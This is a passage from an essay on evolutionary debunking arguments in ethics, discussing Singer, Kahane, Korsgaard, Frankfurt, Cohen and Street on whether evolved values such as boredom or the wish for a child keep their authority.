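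His main example concerns a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people say you should throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. But most also say you should not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, although this would also kill one and save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged cases like these. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the case involved close-up, personal harm, and people who approved of such harm to save lives took longer to answer than those who rejected it.

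Singer attributes the difference to our ancestors' circumstances. For most of human evolution, people could kill only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so there was time for us to evolve a feeling of alarm at such acts. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until the last century or two. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, and concludes that you should push the stranger.

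Singer acknowledges that Greene's results were preliminary and cannot by themselves prove any moral view right or wrong. The longer response times suggest that some people overcame a first reaction, but a person can think for longer and reach a worse answer. Singer therefore needs a separate reason to trust the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He suggests that this judgment is a "rational intuition" that selection did not produce, since selection gave people little concern for strangers as such.

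Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this suggestion in a 2012 paper, whose title Crisp later reused. They were trying to solve a problem left by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found two principles equally rational. Egoism tells each person to pursue only his or her own good. Universal benevolence tells each person to count anyone else's good as much as his or her own, unless it is smaller or less certain. Since these conflict, Sidgwick feared that reason could not tell people what to do. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's solution can be set out as follows:

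1. If selection would have led people to hold a belief about what they ought to do whether or not it was true, the belief loses its justification unless something else supports it.
2. Selection would have led people to favour themselves and their kin whether or not they ought to.
3. Nothing else supports the belief that they ought to.
4. Selection would not have led people to believe in universal benevolence, because those who acted on it would have spent effort on strangers at a cost to themselves and their relatives.
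5. The best explanation of the belief in universal benevolence is that people reached it by using reason, which can discover moral truths.
6. So universal benevolence keeps its justification, while egoism and partiality to kin lose theirs.

The argument narrows one by Sharon Street, who aimed it at every evaluative belief that claims to be objectively true.

### Testing the premises

The principle in the first premise is stronger than it may look. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's condition for trusting an intuition is that no process indifferent to truth plausibly explains it. As Kahane notes, an intuition that fails this condition lacks one ground for trust but isn't necessarily untrustworthy. The argument also needs the claim that the evolutionary explanation removes whatever justification the intuition had. The cult case makes this plausible where people have only the intuition to go on.

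It is doubtful that selection would have produced egoism. Asked whether he would die to save his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane said no, but that he would for two brothers or eight cousins. A full brother shares on average 1/2 of one's genes and a first cousin 1/8, so dying to save *n* relatives who each share a fraction *r* saves *n* × *r* of a genome and loses one. For two brothers (2 × 1/2) or eight cousins (8 × 1/8), the amount saved is exactly 1, which equals the loss. A person built only to spread his genes would therefore die for three brothers, which an egoist who didn't care about his brothers would not do.

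Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that selection would not have favoured egoism as such. They reply that pursuing one's own interests usually raises fitness, while helping strangers at a cost to oneself usually lowers it, so egoism is still much closer to what selection favours. That is a reasonable basis for suspecting a bias towards oneself. But egoism is the view that a person has reason to promote *only* their own good, and Kahane observes that a complete egoist would have done badly in the small, close-knit groups our ancestors lived in. He thinks selection, if anything, explains why most people reject egoism.

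Partiality to kin is a better target, since selection plainly favours it. The dispute is over whether anything else supports it. Sidgwick denied that parents self-evidently owe more to their own children than to someone else whose happiness they could increase just as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree, and adds that a strong feeling of rightness is no better a proof of universal benevolence than of duties to one's children. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer by pointing out that such appeals rest on the intuitions whose origin is in question. This will convince someone who already accepts the debunking argument, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the argument.

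The claim that selection cannot explain universal benevolence also needs care. Kahane warns against "comforting just not so stories", meaning confident assertions that evolution could not have produced a view the writer happens to like. Crisp suggests that universal benevolence might extend an evolved concern for others, much as egoism extends an evolved concern for oneself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that selection would have produced concern for kin, for partners in cooperation and for members of small groups, typically no more than 200 people, but not for outsiders with whom nobody expected to cooperate. That explains why few people feel much for distant strangers, but someone with an evolved sympathy for neighbours might still extend it to everyone through teaching or imagination.

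De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason is the better explanation. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, but the ability to solve practical problems brought with it the ability to do advanced mathematics, and might likewise let us discover moral truths of no use for survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that even if the capacity to make moral judgments is an adaptation, people may work out particular judgments for themselves, as they do in physics.

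Hauskeller objects that if people believe in universal benevolence as a by-product of a useful ability to reason, as the package holds, that explains the belief without assuming it is true. The package shows how people could have grasped moral truths, but not that they have. This is the most damaging objection to the argument's positive half, because it applies even if selection had no direct influence on the belief.

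Crisp, who once defended a version of Sidgwick's two-sided view, now finds self-interest the shakier of its two principles. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants throw away well-being for no reason, and another whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish. He finds the first group's rationality more open to doubt. He also thinks egoism depends on the idea of a self that lasts through time, and he is less confident in that idea than he was. Someone could accept these arguments about value and personal identity without knowing anything about natural selection.

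### What the rebel has left to rebel with

Anyone who rejects evolved values must rely on other values to do so, and those probably evolved too. Universal benevolence, for example, requires counting everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what that good is. Most utilitarians would say that pleasure is good and suffering is bad. But Kahane argues that if selection explains any evaluative belief, it explains the belief that pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an origin in selection undermines a parent's partiality toward their own children, it should undermine this belief too, and universal benevolence would then give no guidance.

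A few views of the good life might survive. Kahane mentions the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths and celibate spiritual communion with God. A utilitarian who gave up every evolved belief might have to promote these and ignore suffering, which Singer did not intend.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already replied that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, then none has an advantage over the others in that respect, and we can choose between them on other grounds. Kahane answered with the example of a cult whose members learn that all their opinions about the leader come from brainwashing. They cannot simply go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

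Another reply is that careful reflection supports the belief that pain is bad, whatever first caused it. But many people say the same of their special duties to their children. One could also assume that pain is bad and infer that selection, by making animals avoid it, happened to steer them towards the truth. But a parent could just as well assume that children have a special claim on their parents and infer that selection steered parents towards that truth. Each of these replies defends the belief that pain is bad in a way that also defends partiality towards one's own children.

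Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, proposes that our hatred of pain did not originate in selection. On his account, animals hated pain from the start, because it really is bad and even simple creatures can respond to its badness. Selection then favoured those for whom injury happened to be painful, since they would avoid it. The usual story is that injury already hurt, and selection then favoured animals that hated the hurt. On Bramble's account, the hatred of pain came before its usefulness, and the usefulness doesn't explain it away.

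Bramble considers a rival account on which pain and the hatred of it evolved together as a general warning system that required few resources. He rejects it because any feeling could then have served as the warning, whereas pain seems by its nature to deserve hatred. But a feeling that evolved to make animals withdraw at once would probably seem that way to them whether or not it was objectively bad. Bramble also offers no biological evidence that the hatred came first, so he shows that the debunking story could be wrong but not that his alternative is likely.

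Singer and de Lazari-Radek now describe their argument as "persuasive but not decisive". A rebel of Stanovich's kind does not need as strong an argument, because he need not claim that his goals are objectively true. He can judge some of his evolved values by others. A man might decide against a third child because he wants to spend more time with the two he has, and both his love for them and his wish for another may have evolved. A few writers propose removing boredom, and someone who wanted to do so because it is unpleasant would be relying on an evolved dislike of unpleasant feelings. Neither person reasons badly, but the evolutionary origin of a value does not decide whether either of them keeps it. According to the Philosophy for Life article on Stanovich, most ancient Greeks would not have called this a rebellion, because they thought that people who became rational were fulfilling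 their nature.

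## The view that a value binds if it survives reflection

The father who decides against a third child uses some of his desires to judge another. On one view, a value gets its authority from this kind of judgment. It gives someone a reason to act if they still approve of it after understanding where it came from and what it does. Philosophers call this approval reflective endorsement.

The best-known recent work on the idea is *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), based on 1992 lectures by Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who builds on Immanuel Kant. Korsgaard asks what justifies the claims that morality makes on people. She calls this the normative question and separates it from the question of why people behave morally. The eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard observes that this might be a reasonable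 explanation of how moral practices arose, but people who believed it would stop feeling committed to those practices. The chapter "Reflective endorsement" describes the general worry that the true explanation of our moral beliefs might not sustain them.

The normative question arises only for a being that can step back from its own impulses. Korsgaard thinks that other animals attend to the world and not to their own minds, so they act on their desires without questioning them. A human can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, and until they answer, the desire no longer settles what they do. In Korsgaard's view, to call something a reason is to say that it has passed this scrutiny. McDowell's wolf began this kind of scrutiny when it acquired reason and wondered why it should hunt.

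In a later lecture, *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that scientists who find the beginnings of morality in the altruism of apes have neglected "normative self-government", the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. This capacity concerns the form of a motive rather than its content, so someone who comforts a stranger purely out of sympathy does a good thing without exercising it. Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, illustrates the capacity with Kant's example of a man who needs a loan, knows he can't repay it, and feels like promising to repay it anyway, but stops to ask whether that would be wrong.

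Some scientists think other animals have norms too. The primatologist Frans de Waal (2013) points out that nonhuman primates reconcile after conflicts, protest against unequal shares and break up fights, which he describes as correcting departures from an ideal. But an ape could do all this without asking whether harmony is worth pursuing, so the normative question may still be unique to humans.

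### Korsgaard's test of an evolutionary theory

The blog post *Normativity and Motivation* quotes a long passage from Korsgaard's book in which she imagines a theory on which right actions are those that help to preserve the species and wrong actions are those that harm it. According to the theory, humans have therefore evolved deep and powerful instincts in favour of doing right. Korsgaard supposes that someone has proved the theory, which would then explain moral motives well. These motives would have the same kind of power as the sexual drive and the urge to protect one's children, which can lead people to act against their own happiness.

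She then asks readers to imagine that they believe the theory and that morality requires them to give up their lives or hurt someone they love. You might wonder why the preservation of the species should count for so much more than the happiness of the people in it. In her second case, you have Jews in your house and Nazis at the door. You feel you must risk death rather than give them away, but you believe this feeling comes from an instinct for preserving the species. You might ask why you should die to help preserve the species that produced the Nazis. The theory would explain why you felt obliged without justifying the sacrifice to you.

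Modern biologists would not put the theory this way, since selection doesn't generally favour traits for the good of the species. But the modern version would do no better on the test, because few people would think it worth dying to spread copies of their genes.

However, the imaginary theory makes two claims, and the test counts against only the first. The first is that actions are right because they preserve the species. The second is that an instinct causes people to want to do them. Someone who accepted only the second could still say that she is hiding the people in her house because the Nazis would murder them. An instinct may explain why this moves her, but her reason is the danger they are in. Learning about the instinct should weaken her resolve only if it takes away something she was relying on.

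### Frankfurt on desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of how people side with or against their own desires. He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In a 1971 paper, he described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires he acts on.

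Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, argues that wanting something only gives a person "a problem", which is whether to identify with the desire or reject it. Many philosophers think instead that it always gives the person at least a weak reason to get what they want. For Frankfurt, a person identifies with a desire by accepting it as their own and giving it some place among their priorities, perhaps a very low one, and rejects it by giving it no place at all. He imagines feeling a sudden desire to kill the son he loves, and being horrified by it. Firing his pistol would satisfy the desire, but he thinks he has no reason to fire, and that it would be preposterous to say he has a weak reason that stronger ones happen to outweigh.

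Frankfurt says that a desire a person has rejected but can't resist rules him only as a tyrant would. This is close to Butler's distinction between force and authority, except that Frankfurt bases authority on the person's own acceptance instead of on a conscience that God put in charge. Korsgaard also uses Butler's distinction. She says that reflection doesn't always control what people do, but that people who act against its conclusions punish themselves with guilt and regret.

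On Frankfurt's account, a person can identify with a desire without enthusiasm, by accepting it in "weary resignation". A person who cares about something also wants to go on wanting it, and will try to revive the desire if it starts to fade. By contrast, someone may willingly act on an urge to flick away a crumb and not mind if the urge disappears. By this measure, most parents care about their children but few people care about sugar, though selection gave them a desire for both.

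### When an origin matters

Korsgaard shows how learning the cause of a feeling can change someone's approval of it. A lawyer's client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress this will. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she has read Hume and believes his explanation of this disapproval. People disapprove of unjust acts because such acts tend to bring down the system of justice, and the feeling extends even to the rare unjust act that does no such damage. Suppressing the will would be secret and would do a lot of good. The lawyer may still feel too ashamed to do it, but she no longer thinks the shame gives her a reason not to.

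The explanation has this effect because the lawyer believed her disapproval depended on a harm, and this case involves no such harm. If she had cared about carrying out her client's last wishes for their own sake, Hume's explanation would have given her no reason to change her mind.

Origins matter even less to Frankfurt. He holds that people become responsible for their characters by accepting their dispositions, including ones they didn't cause. He supposes that people love living "as an outcome of natural selection", but he still treats this love as a source of reasons. Someone who acts to save his own life has a reason to do so, even if he has no particular plans for the rest of it. But Frankfurt also thinks that love can be misguided when its object isn't what the lover took it to be, and an evolutionary explanation could reveal such a mistake.

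On both accounts, a value's evolutionary origin matters only if knowing about it changes what a person endorses. This leaves unclear how the accounts apply to people who never find out. One could ask what they would endorse if they knew, but Frankfurt leaves open whether to count what people would care about if they were better informed.

### A pianist and a would-be father

To apply the test to an evolved value, a person can take four steps:

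1. Notice the desire and hold off acting on it.
2. Learn what caused it and what it does now.
3. Ask whether one's approval of it depended on anything that has turned out to be false.
4. See whether one still wants the desire to guide what one does.

A pianist has played the same Bach prelude every morning for a year, and she is getting bored and wants to move on. Suppose boredom evolved because animals that stayed too long at a nearly exhausted patch of food did worse than those that left, and she learns this. If she had taken her boredom as a sign that she had nothing more to gain from the prelude, she now has a reason to check. Perhaps her playing is still improving, and she is bored only because the notes are familiar. Then her feeling, like the lawyer's, is a good guide in most cases but not in this one, and she may decide to keep playing the prelude.

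Another pianist could learn the same facts and decide to move on. She never treated her boredom as a sign of anything. She likes learning new music. If she wants novelty for its own sake, as Yudkowsky thinks people now do, it doesn't matter to her that the desire once helped animals find food. She is glad to be someone who moves on, and nothing she has learned would change that.

Frankfurt lists freedom from "endlessly stupefying boredom" among the things people can't help caring about. He grants that a sensible person might accept endless boredom for the sake of something else, but finds it unintelligible that anyone would seek it for its own sake. This is a concern to avoid a feeling, and it doesn't support the second pianist's desire for variety, because someone who never tired of the prelude could avoid boredom while playing nothing else. If variety has authority for the second pianist,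 that is because she wants it and wants to go on wanting it. She might also be able to change this desire in a way she would approve of afterwards, which the test as it stands does not rule out.

Suppose a man wants a child and learns that natural selection may have given him this wish, although his family's expectations could also explain it. If he had hoped to live on through his descendants, he loses that reason, because his share of their genes halves with each generation. But if he looks forward to raising and loving a child, he can approve of the wish as fully as before, because nothing he has learned shows that he is wrong about what that would be like.

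Other men could reach different conclusions from the same facts. One might approve of his wish for a child but rank it below his work or his partner's wishes. Another might notice that he wants a child only right after visiting his parents, and decide that the wish isn't really his. None of these men is necessarily mistaken, because each judges the desire by the other things he cares about, which differ from man to man.

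The test is likely to give a firmer result for love of a child who already exists. Frankfurt argues that children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that parents don't ordinarily love their children for some exceptional value they see in them. On his view, this love makes a child's need a reason to help. It is also love for a particular child, whom no other could replace. A man who wants a child but doesn't have one has no such individual to love, though he may love the idea of family life.

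Korsgaard would explain the difference by practical identity, her term for a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. This can include being someone's father or friend. A man who values himself as a father can't abandon his child without losing part of that identity. A childless man may have no comparable identity as a future parent.

### Approval as an evolved habit

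An obvious objection is that approval evolved too. If selection gave people a wish for children, it could also have given them a tendency to approve of that wish. The wish would then pass the test whatever its merits.

Korsgaard finds material for a reply in Hume and an earlier philosopher, Francis Hutcheson. Hutcheson argued that people can judge their moral sense only from a point of view they already have, such as the moral sense itself, concern for others or self-interest. Nobody can give up all of these and still ask whether something is good. As Korsgaard reads him, Hume built a test on this idea, in which a mental faculty has authority if people approve of it when they use it to judge its own workings. The moral sense passes this test because people who learn that it comes from sympathy think well of sympathy, but reason fails because the more people reason about whether their reasoning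 is reliable, the less confident they become in its results.

Self-approval alone is too easy a test. Hutcheson discussed an imaginary moral sense that approves of malice, and such a sense might well approve of itself. Hume's moral sense also has the support of self-interest, because he thought that kind people are happier and better liked. This makes his test harder to pass, but self-interest is as much a product of evolution as sympathy is.

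Korsgaard has suggested how the authority of reflection might have evolved. According to Mihailov, her 2010 lecture proposes that our ancestors came to govern themselves by dominating their own instincts the way one social animal dominates another. A low-ranking animal may give way without any threat, which looks to Korsgaard like a recognition of authority. Mihailov thinks that fear explains it better. In one experiment, low-ranking male macaques kept away from females while the dominant male watched from a transparent box, but approached them as soon as the experimenters removed him. If Mihailov is right, dominance involves force without authority, and Korsgaard needs another account of how self-government began. Even a correct account would only explain self-government, not justify it, by Korsgaard's own distinction between the two.

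The objection is strongest against views on which approval is a way of detecting moral truth. Kahane's cult members lost their grounds for thinking their leader great because they took his greatness to be a fact about him. Frankfurt doesn't think that what people care about has to match any such fact. He says that a person could be free, with desires in complete harmony, even if this had come about by chance. It seems to follow that someone who owed this harmony to brainwashing, and was still wholehearted after finding out, would be no worse off. Many people will think this is too much to accept in order to answer the objection.

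### Where the questions stop

If a desire gets its authority from a higher-order desire, one can ask where the higher-order desire gets its own. A man could want to be moved by his wish for a child, then wonder whether he should want that, and so on without end. Frankfurt's early answer was that a decisive commitment stops the series. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* quotes Gary Watson's 1975 objection that this is arbitrary, since it just means refusing to go any higher. Frankfurt later admitted that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

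In his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt relies on wholeheartedness instead. A person is wholehearted about a desire when he has no conflicting desire about it at any level. He doesn't have to work through an endless series of desires to reach this state, and he can't reach it just by deciding to, because people don't choose what they love. This answers the charge that the person stops by an arbitrary decision. It doesn't show that he has stopped in a good place, but Frankfurt thinks that once people know all they can about themselves and the things they care about, "there is nothing else to get right".

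Korsgaard thinks there is more to get right. Having dismissed her disapproval, the lawyer may be inclined to do whatever is most useful, but she can ask whether that inclination is a reason either. Korsgaard answers with Kant's principle that people should act only on a policy they could will as a law. She admits that this doesn't settle whose interests the law should take into account, since an egoist could adopt a law that covers only her own life. Korsgaard therefore adds another argument:

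1. A reflective being cannot act without treating something as a reason.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities, such as friend, daughter or citizen.
3. She needs practical identities because she is human, which here means a reflective animal.
4. Her identities can give her reasons only if it matters whether such animals live up to their identities.
5. So if she acts at all, she must value her own humanity.

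The fourth step is the doubtful one. Korsgaard and Frankfurt agree that things are important because they are important to someone. Korsgaard infers that people must take themselves to be important, but a mother's love can make her child important to her without her thinking that she herself is important. Korsgaard also concedes that consistency alone would not make anyone value other people's humanity. She therefore adds an argument, adapted from Ludwig Wittgenstein's case against a private language, that reasons cannot be private to one person.

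Even if all these arguments succeed, they give an agent little reason to have children or seek novelty. Someone can value humanity without wanting children, and can respect other people while playing the same prelude every day.

### Cohen's Mafioso

In a reply printed with Korsgaard's lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined an idealised member of the Mafia who sees no reason to keep a promise just because he made it, or to relieve suffering just because it is suffering. He lives by a code of strength and honour, which matters to him as much as morality matters to most people. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he would lose his sense of who he is if he failed. On Korsgaard's account of identity, he seems obliged to do the hideous thing.

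Cohen also doubted that breaking an obligation always threatens a person's identity. As the blogger Downing explains, Cohen thought an act could be wrong and still typical of the person who does it.

Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a real obligation to follow his code, because endorsement creates obligations. But she argued that he has a deeper obligation to give it up, because anyone who reflects ought to continue until there is nothing left to question. If the Mafioso asked why it matters that he is strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because he is a human being who needs some identity. He would then have to value humanity in general, which he could not do while remaining a Mafioso. The paper *Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard on similar grounds, arguing that Cohen overlooks the role of inadequate reflection in immoral action.

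This reply depends on the argument about humanity. If that argument works, the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon, but otherwise he has no reason to expect that more reflection would change his mind, and he may already have reflected more than most decent people. Given the doubts about the argument's fourth step, Korsgaard has not shown that he is wrong. She also does not establish in her lectures that a deeper obligation always outweighs a shallower one, since she allows that the two can conflict.

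Frankfurt's theory gives him less to say against the Mafioso. He would call it irrational to love death or misery for its own sake, or to be willing to destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger, but a desire for honour is easy to understand. He accepts that when people love incompatible things, they may be unable to settle the conflict by reasoning, and may have to keep apart or "slug it out".

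Cohen's Mafioso case is a stronger objection to reflective endorsement as a theory of morality than as a way for the pianist to decide what to play. The Mafioso wrongs his victims whatever he endorses, but the pianist wrongs nobody by tiring of Bach or by playing him every morning. The man who wants a child can use the test to find out whether he still approves of his wish, but his approval does not settle what he owes his partner or the child.

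## Whether there is a standard of value beyond what evolution gave us

If the Mafioso wrongs his victims no matter what he endorses, that suggests a standard of value that doesn't depend on what he cares about. Value realists go further and think some standard holds no matter what anyone cares about. If they are right, a reflective agent could compare its evolved values with that standard. It might find that raising children is worth doing, or that a monotonous life is bad even for someone who enjoys it.

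The philosopher Sharon Street thinks evolution gives us good reason to reject realism about value. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines realism as the claim that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires, approval, disapproval and judgements about reasons. Realists can agree that Hitler would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights, but they think that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else might think about it, even after reflection.

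Her argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be valuable.
2. Realists must either deny or assert that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If they deny it, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong.
4. If they assert it, they must hold that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
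5. Neither position is acceptable, so we should reject realism.

### How selection shaped judgements about reasons

Street defends the first premise by asking what would have become of ancestors with very different values. Street lists six judgements that people widely accept across times and cultures, then reverses each one. Creatures that saw an action's danger as a reason to do it would have walked off cliffs, and creatures that saw kinship as a reason to attack would have killed their young.

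| Common judgement | Reversed version |
|---|---|
| If something would help you survive, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
| If something would benefit a relative, that is a reason to do it. | It is a reason not to do it. |
| People owe more help to their own children than to strangers. | They owe more help to strangers. |
| If someone treats you well, that is a reason to treat them well. | It is a reason to harm them. |
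| If someone is altruistic, that is a reason to admire and reward them. | It is a reason to condemn and punish them. |
| If someone harms you on purpose, that is a reason to avoid them or seek their punishment. | It is a reason to seek their company and reward them. |

The advantage of the first judgement is obvious. Shared genes explain the next two, and the last three encourage people to exchange help and avoid those who would harm them. Street says that if most people held the reversed judgements, that would be powerful evidence that selection had little influence on our values.

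Street thinks selection acted on older "basic evaluative tendencies", which are unreflective feelings that something is called for, rather than directly on these judgements. A bird may feel drawn to feed its chicks, and a chimpanzee may feel that a threat to her infant demands a response. Selection can only act on heritable differences, and whether someone accepts that one ought to return favours probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing. A full judgement also requires language and the ability to step back and question it, which came late in evolution. The older tendencies shape people's full judgements but don't dictate them. If humans had evolved more like lions, males would often have felt that killing another male's young was called for, and people's considered views about infanticide would presumably be different.

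Boredom looks like one of these basic tendencies, since a bored person feels pushed to stop before judging whether to. The belief that a varied life is better than a monotonous one is a full judgement. Street's list doesn't include boredom, this belief, or the wish for a child. Street's argument still holds, because its premise is only that selection shaped a large share of our values. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative but thinks the outline is secure enough.

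### If selection was unrelated to the truth

If selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, relying on them would be like what Street describes as setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat would get there only by luck. A creature could value so many things that our ancestors would have been very unlikely to hit on the right ones. Parents who think their children's lives are valuable would therefore probably be wrong.

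A realist might reply that people can correct their evolved values by reflecting on them. They have spent thousands of years criticising their values, and many have abandoned the belief that outsiders count for less. Street agrees that reflection has changed much, but she points out that people always assess some values by relying on others. If all their values were unreliable from the start, they have been using unreliable values to judge the rest. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise denies that moral reflection is independent of evolution's influence.

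Logic can still expose a conflict between values. A man may notice that he believes both that all children matter equally and that his own matter more. But he can't decide by logic alone which belief to give up, so he has to rely on some other judgement about value.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that he can discover which belief is true by using reason, a by-product of practical problem-solving. Street replies that an ability to detect independent truths about value would have to be highly specialised, and that such abilities, like the human eye in its present form, don't arise as side effects of selection for something else. The comparison with the eye is not entirely fair, since people can do advanced mathematics without a special organ for it. But the realist still has to explain how general reasoning could lead to truths about value without starting from some judgement about value.

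### If selection favoured those who grasped the truth

The realist's other option, which Street calls the tracking account, is to say that selection made people good at recognising what is valuable. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection might have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed.

She prefers what she calls the adaptive link account. A reflex connects a hot surface with pulling one's hand away. The judgement that a favour is a reason to return it likewise connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors reproduce. Street gives three arguments for her account:

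- It is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths about value.
- It is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn, but nobody can fall over a truth about value or be eaten by one. A mother who believed she should feed her children left more descendants because she fed them, whether or not the belief was true.
- It explains more, including why people tend to favour their own group even though many now think this is wrong. It also explains why nobody regards the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it.

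Some realists identify goodness with a natural property, which our ancestors might have been able to detect. Street replies that we would still have to work out which property it is, and we could do so only by relying on our evolved judgements.

In *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a philosophy seminar handout, Selim Berker finds gaps in Street's own explanation, the adaptive link account. It assumes that people who judge that they have reason to do something will be motivated strongly enough to do it. It also doesn't explain why our ancestors evolved judgements about reasons when motivation alone might have been enough. These criticisms are fair, but the gaps could probably be filled without appealing to independent truths.

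Berker also points out that the argument establishes less than Street suggests. At most, it shows that either realism is false or we know very little about value. Street finds the second possibility far-fetched, but the philosopher Richard Joyce accepts something close to it for morality. In *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Bartle (2022) explains that Joyce compares morality to a useful fiction, which people came to believe because it encouraged them to cooperate. Joyce has defended the error theory, according to which moral claims are meant to state facts but there are no such facts. If this theory is right, nobody has a moral duty to have children, though anyone may still want them.

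### Street's constructivism

Street's own solution is to make value depend on valuing. "Before life began, nothing was valuable", she writes. Then creatures that valued things evolved, because those that valued certain things tended to survive. Selection shaped people's attitudes, and what is good or bad for them depends on those attitudes, so it is no coincidence that breaking one's bones is bad and that selection led people to think so.

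She favours a form of constructivism, the view that an agent's reasons follow from its own values once these are consistent and informed. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her 2008 definition, on which a fact is a reason for a person to do something if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgements about reasons. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. A man who thinks outsiders deserve less is mistaken if his other values, together with the facts, would lead him to reject that belief. His reflection has to start from his evolved values, and he can correct them only by using other values and facts.

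Korsgaard, who based authority on reflective endorsement, thought that anyone who reflected far enough would come to value humanity. Street's constructivism doesn't guarantee that people will agree on anything, because they may start from different values.

Suppose a woman values looking after people and wants a child, and still does once she knows what having one would involve. She has a reason to have a child, however her wish evolved. A man who has never wanted a child, and whose other values don't require one, has no reason to have one and isn't overlooking anything.

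Boredom works the same way. The pianist who likes learning new music has a reason to leave the Bach prelude. But an agent that doesn't mind repetition, and has no other aim that variety would serve, has no reason to vary what it does. Foot's theory might count this agent as defective if it belonged to a species whose members needed to get bored. Constructivism doesn't, because the needs of an agent's species affect the agent's reasons only through what the agent values.

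This also limits what people can tell one another. A father may be right that he has reason to value family life, but wrong that his childless daughter has the same reason. To find out, he would have to learn what she cares about.

### Survival, pleasure and the third factor

Many realists think Street has overlooked a possible link between selection and value. Our ancestors didn't need to perceive truths about value if something else, a "third factor", made certain judgements both useful and true. Robert Nozick proposed a link of this kind in 1981, long before Street's paper. Helping one's children raises fitness because it does them good, and on most views that benefit is also what makes it right.

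David Enoch developed such a reply in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. The reply assumes that survival is good. Selection favoured judgements that led our ancestors to do what helped them survive. If survival is good, these judgements also led them towards something good, even though goodness played no part in selection.

But this assumption does little to support the wish for a child. Pregnancy and childbirth have killed many women, and selection can favour reproduction at the parent's expense. Enoch's reply would support the wish only if we also assumed that producing new people is good, which is much more controversial than assuming that staying alive is good.

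Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts from pleasure and pain. Nourishing food, sex, status and the welfare of their children helped people reproduce, and selection often led people to value such things by making them pleasant. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, then selection also made these things good, and people who came to believe they were good were usually right, without needing a special ability to detect goodness.

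Skarsaune's argument doesn't depend on showing that pleasure really is good. It divides into two cases:

1. If pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, selection has pushed many of our most important judgements towards the truth.
2. If not, many or most of our judgements about value are false anyway. People would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that they have more reason to eat food they like than food they dislike.

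In the second case, realism leads to the scepticism Street describes, but Skarsaune argues that this is no objection, because the scepticism would be correct.

The first case leaves out evolved judgements that don't work through pleasure or pain. Skarsaune thinks these have a weaker hold on people. Christian ethics tells people not to repay harm with harm, Nietzsche attacked the admiration of altruism, and many people reject favouritism towards their own group. Partiality towards one's children is harder to treat this way because it is one of the strongest evolved values, and the pleasure parents take in their children doesn't explain why they would owe them more than they owe strangers. At most, that pleasure makes looking after them good for the parents.

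For boredom and the wish for a child, Skarsaune's starting point often leads to the same practical conclusions as constructivism. Boredom is unpleasant, so the bored person has a reason to escape it. If someone would enjoy raising a child, that is a reason to have one. But someone who enjoys a song as much on the hundredth hearing as on the first loses no pleasure by hearing it again. A realist who thinks this person is missing something must posit a further independent value, such as variety, and explain how selection could have led us to recognise it.

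### Whether the third factor assumes the answer

Street argues that these replies are "trivially question-begging". The question was whether we can trust our evolved judgements about value, and the replies use one of those judgements to defend the rest.

As Berker explains, Street illustrates the problem by comparing two defences of eyesight. In the first, you judge that there are six chairs in the room, notice that your evolved eyesight led you to this judgement, and conclude that your eyesight is reliable. This gives you no reason to trust it. The second defence is that animals bump into medium-sized objects, eat them and get eaten by them, so those that saw accurately were more likely to survive. This argument also relies on perception, but it explains why accurate perception would have been useful. Street thinks third-factor replies resemble the first defence.

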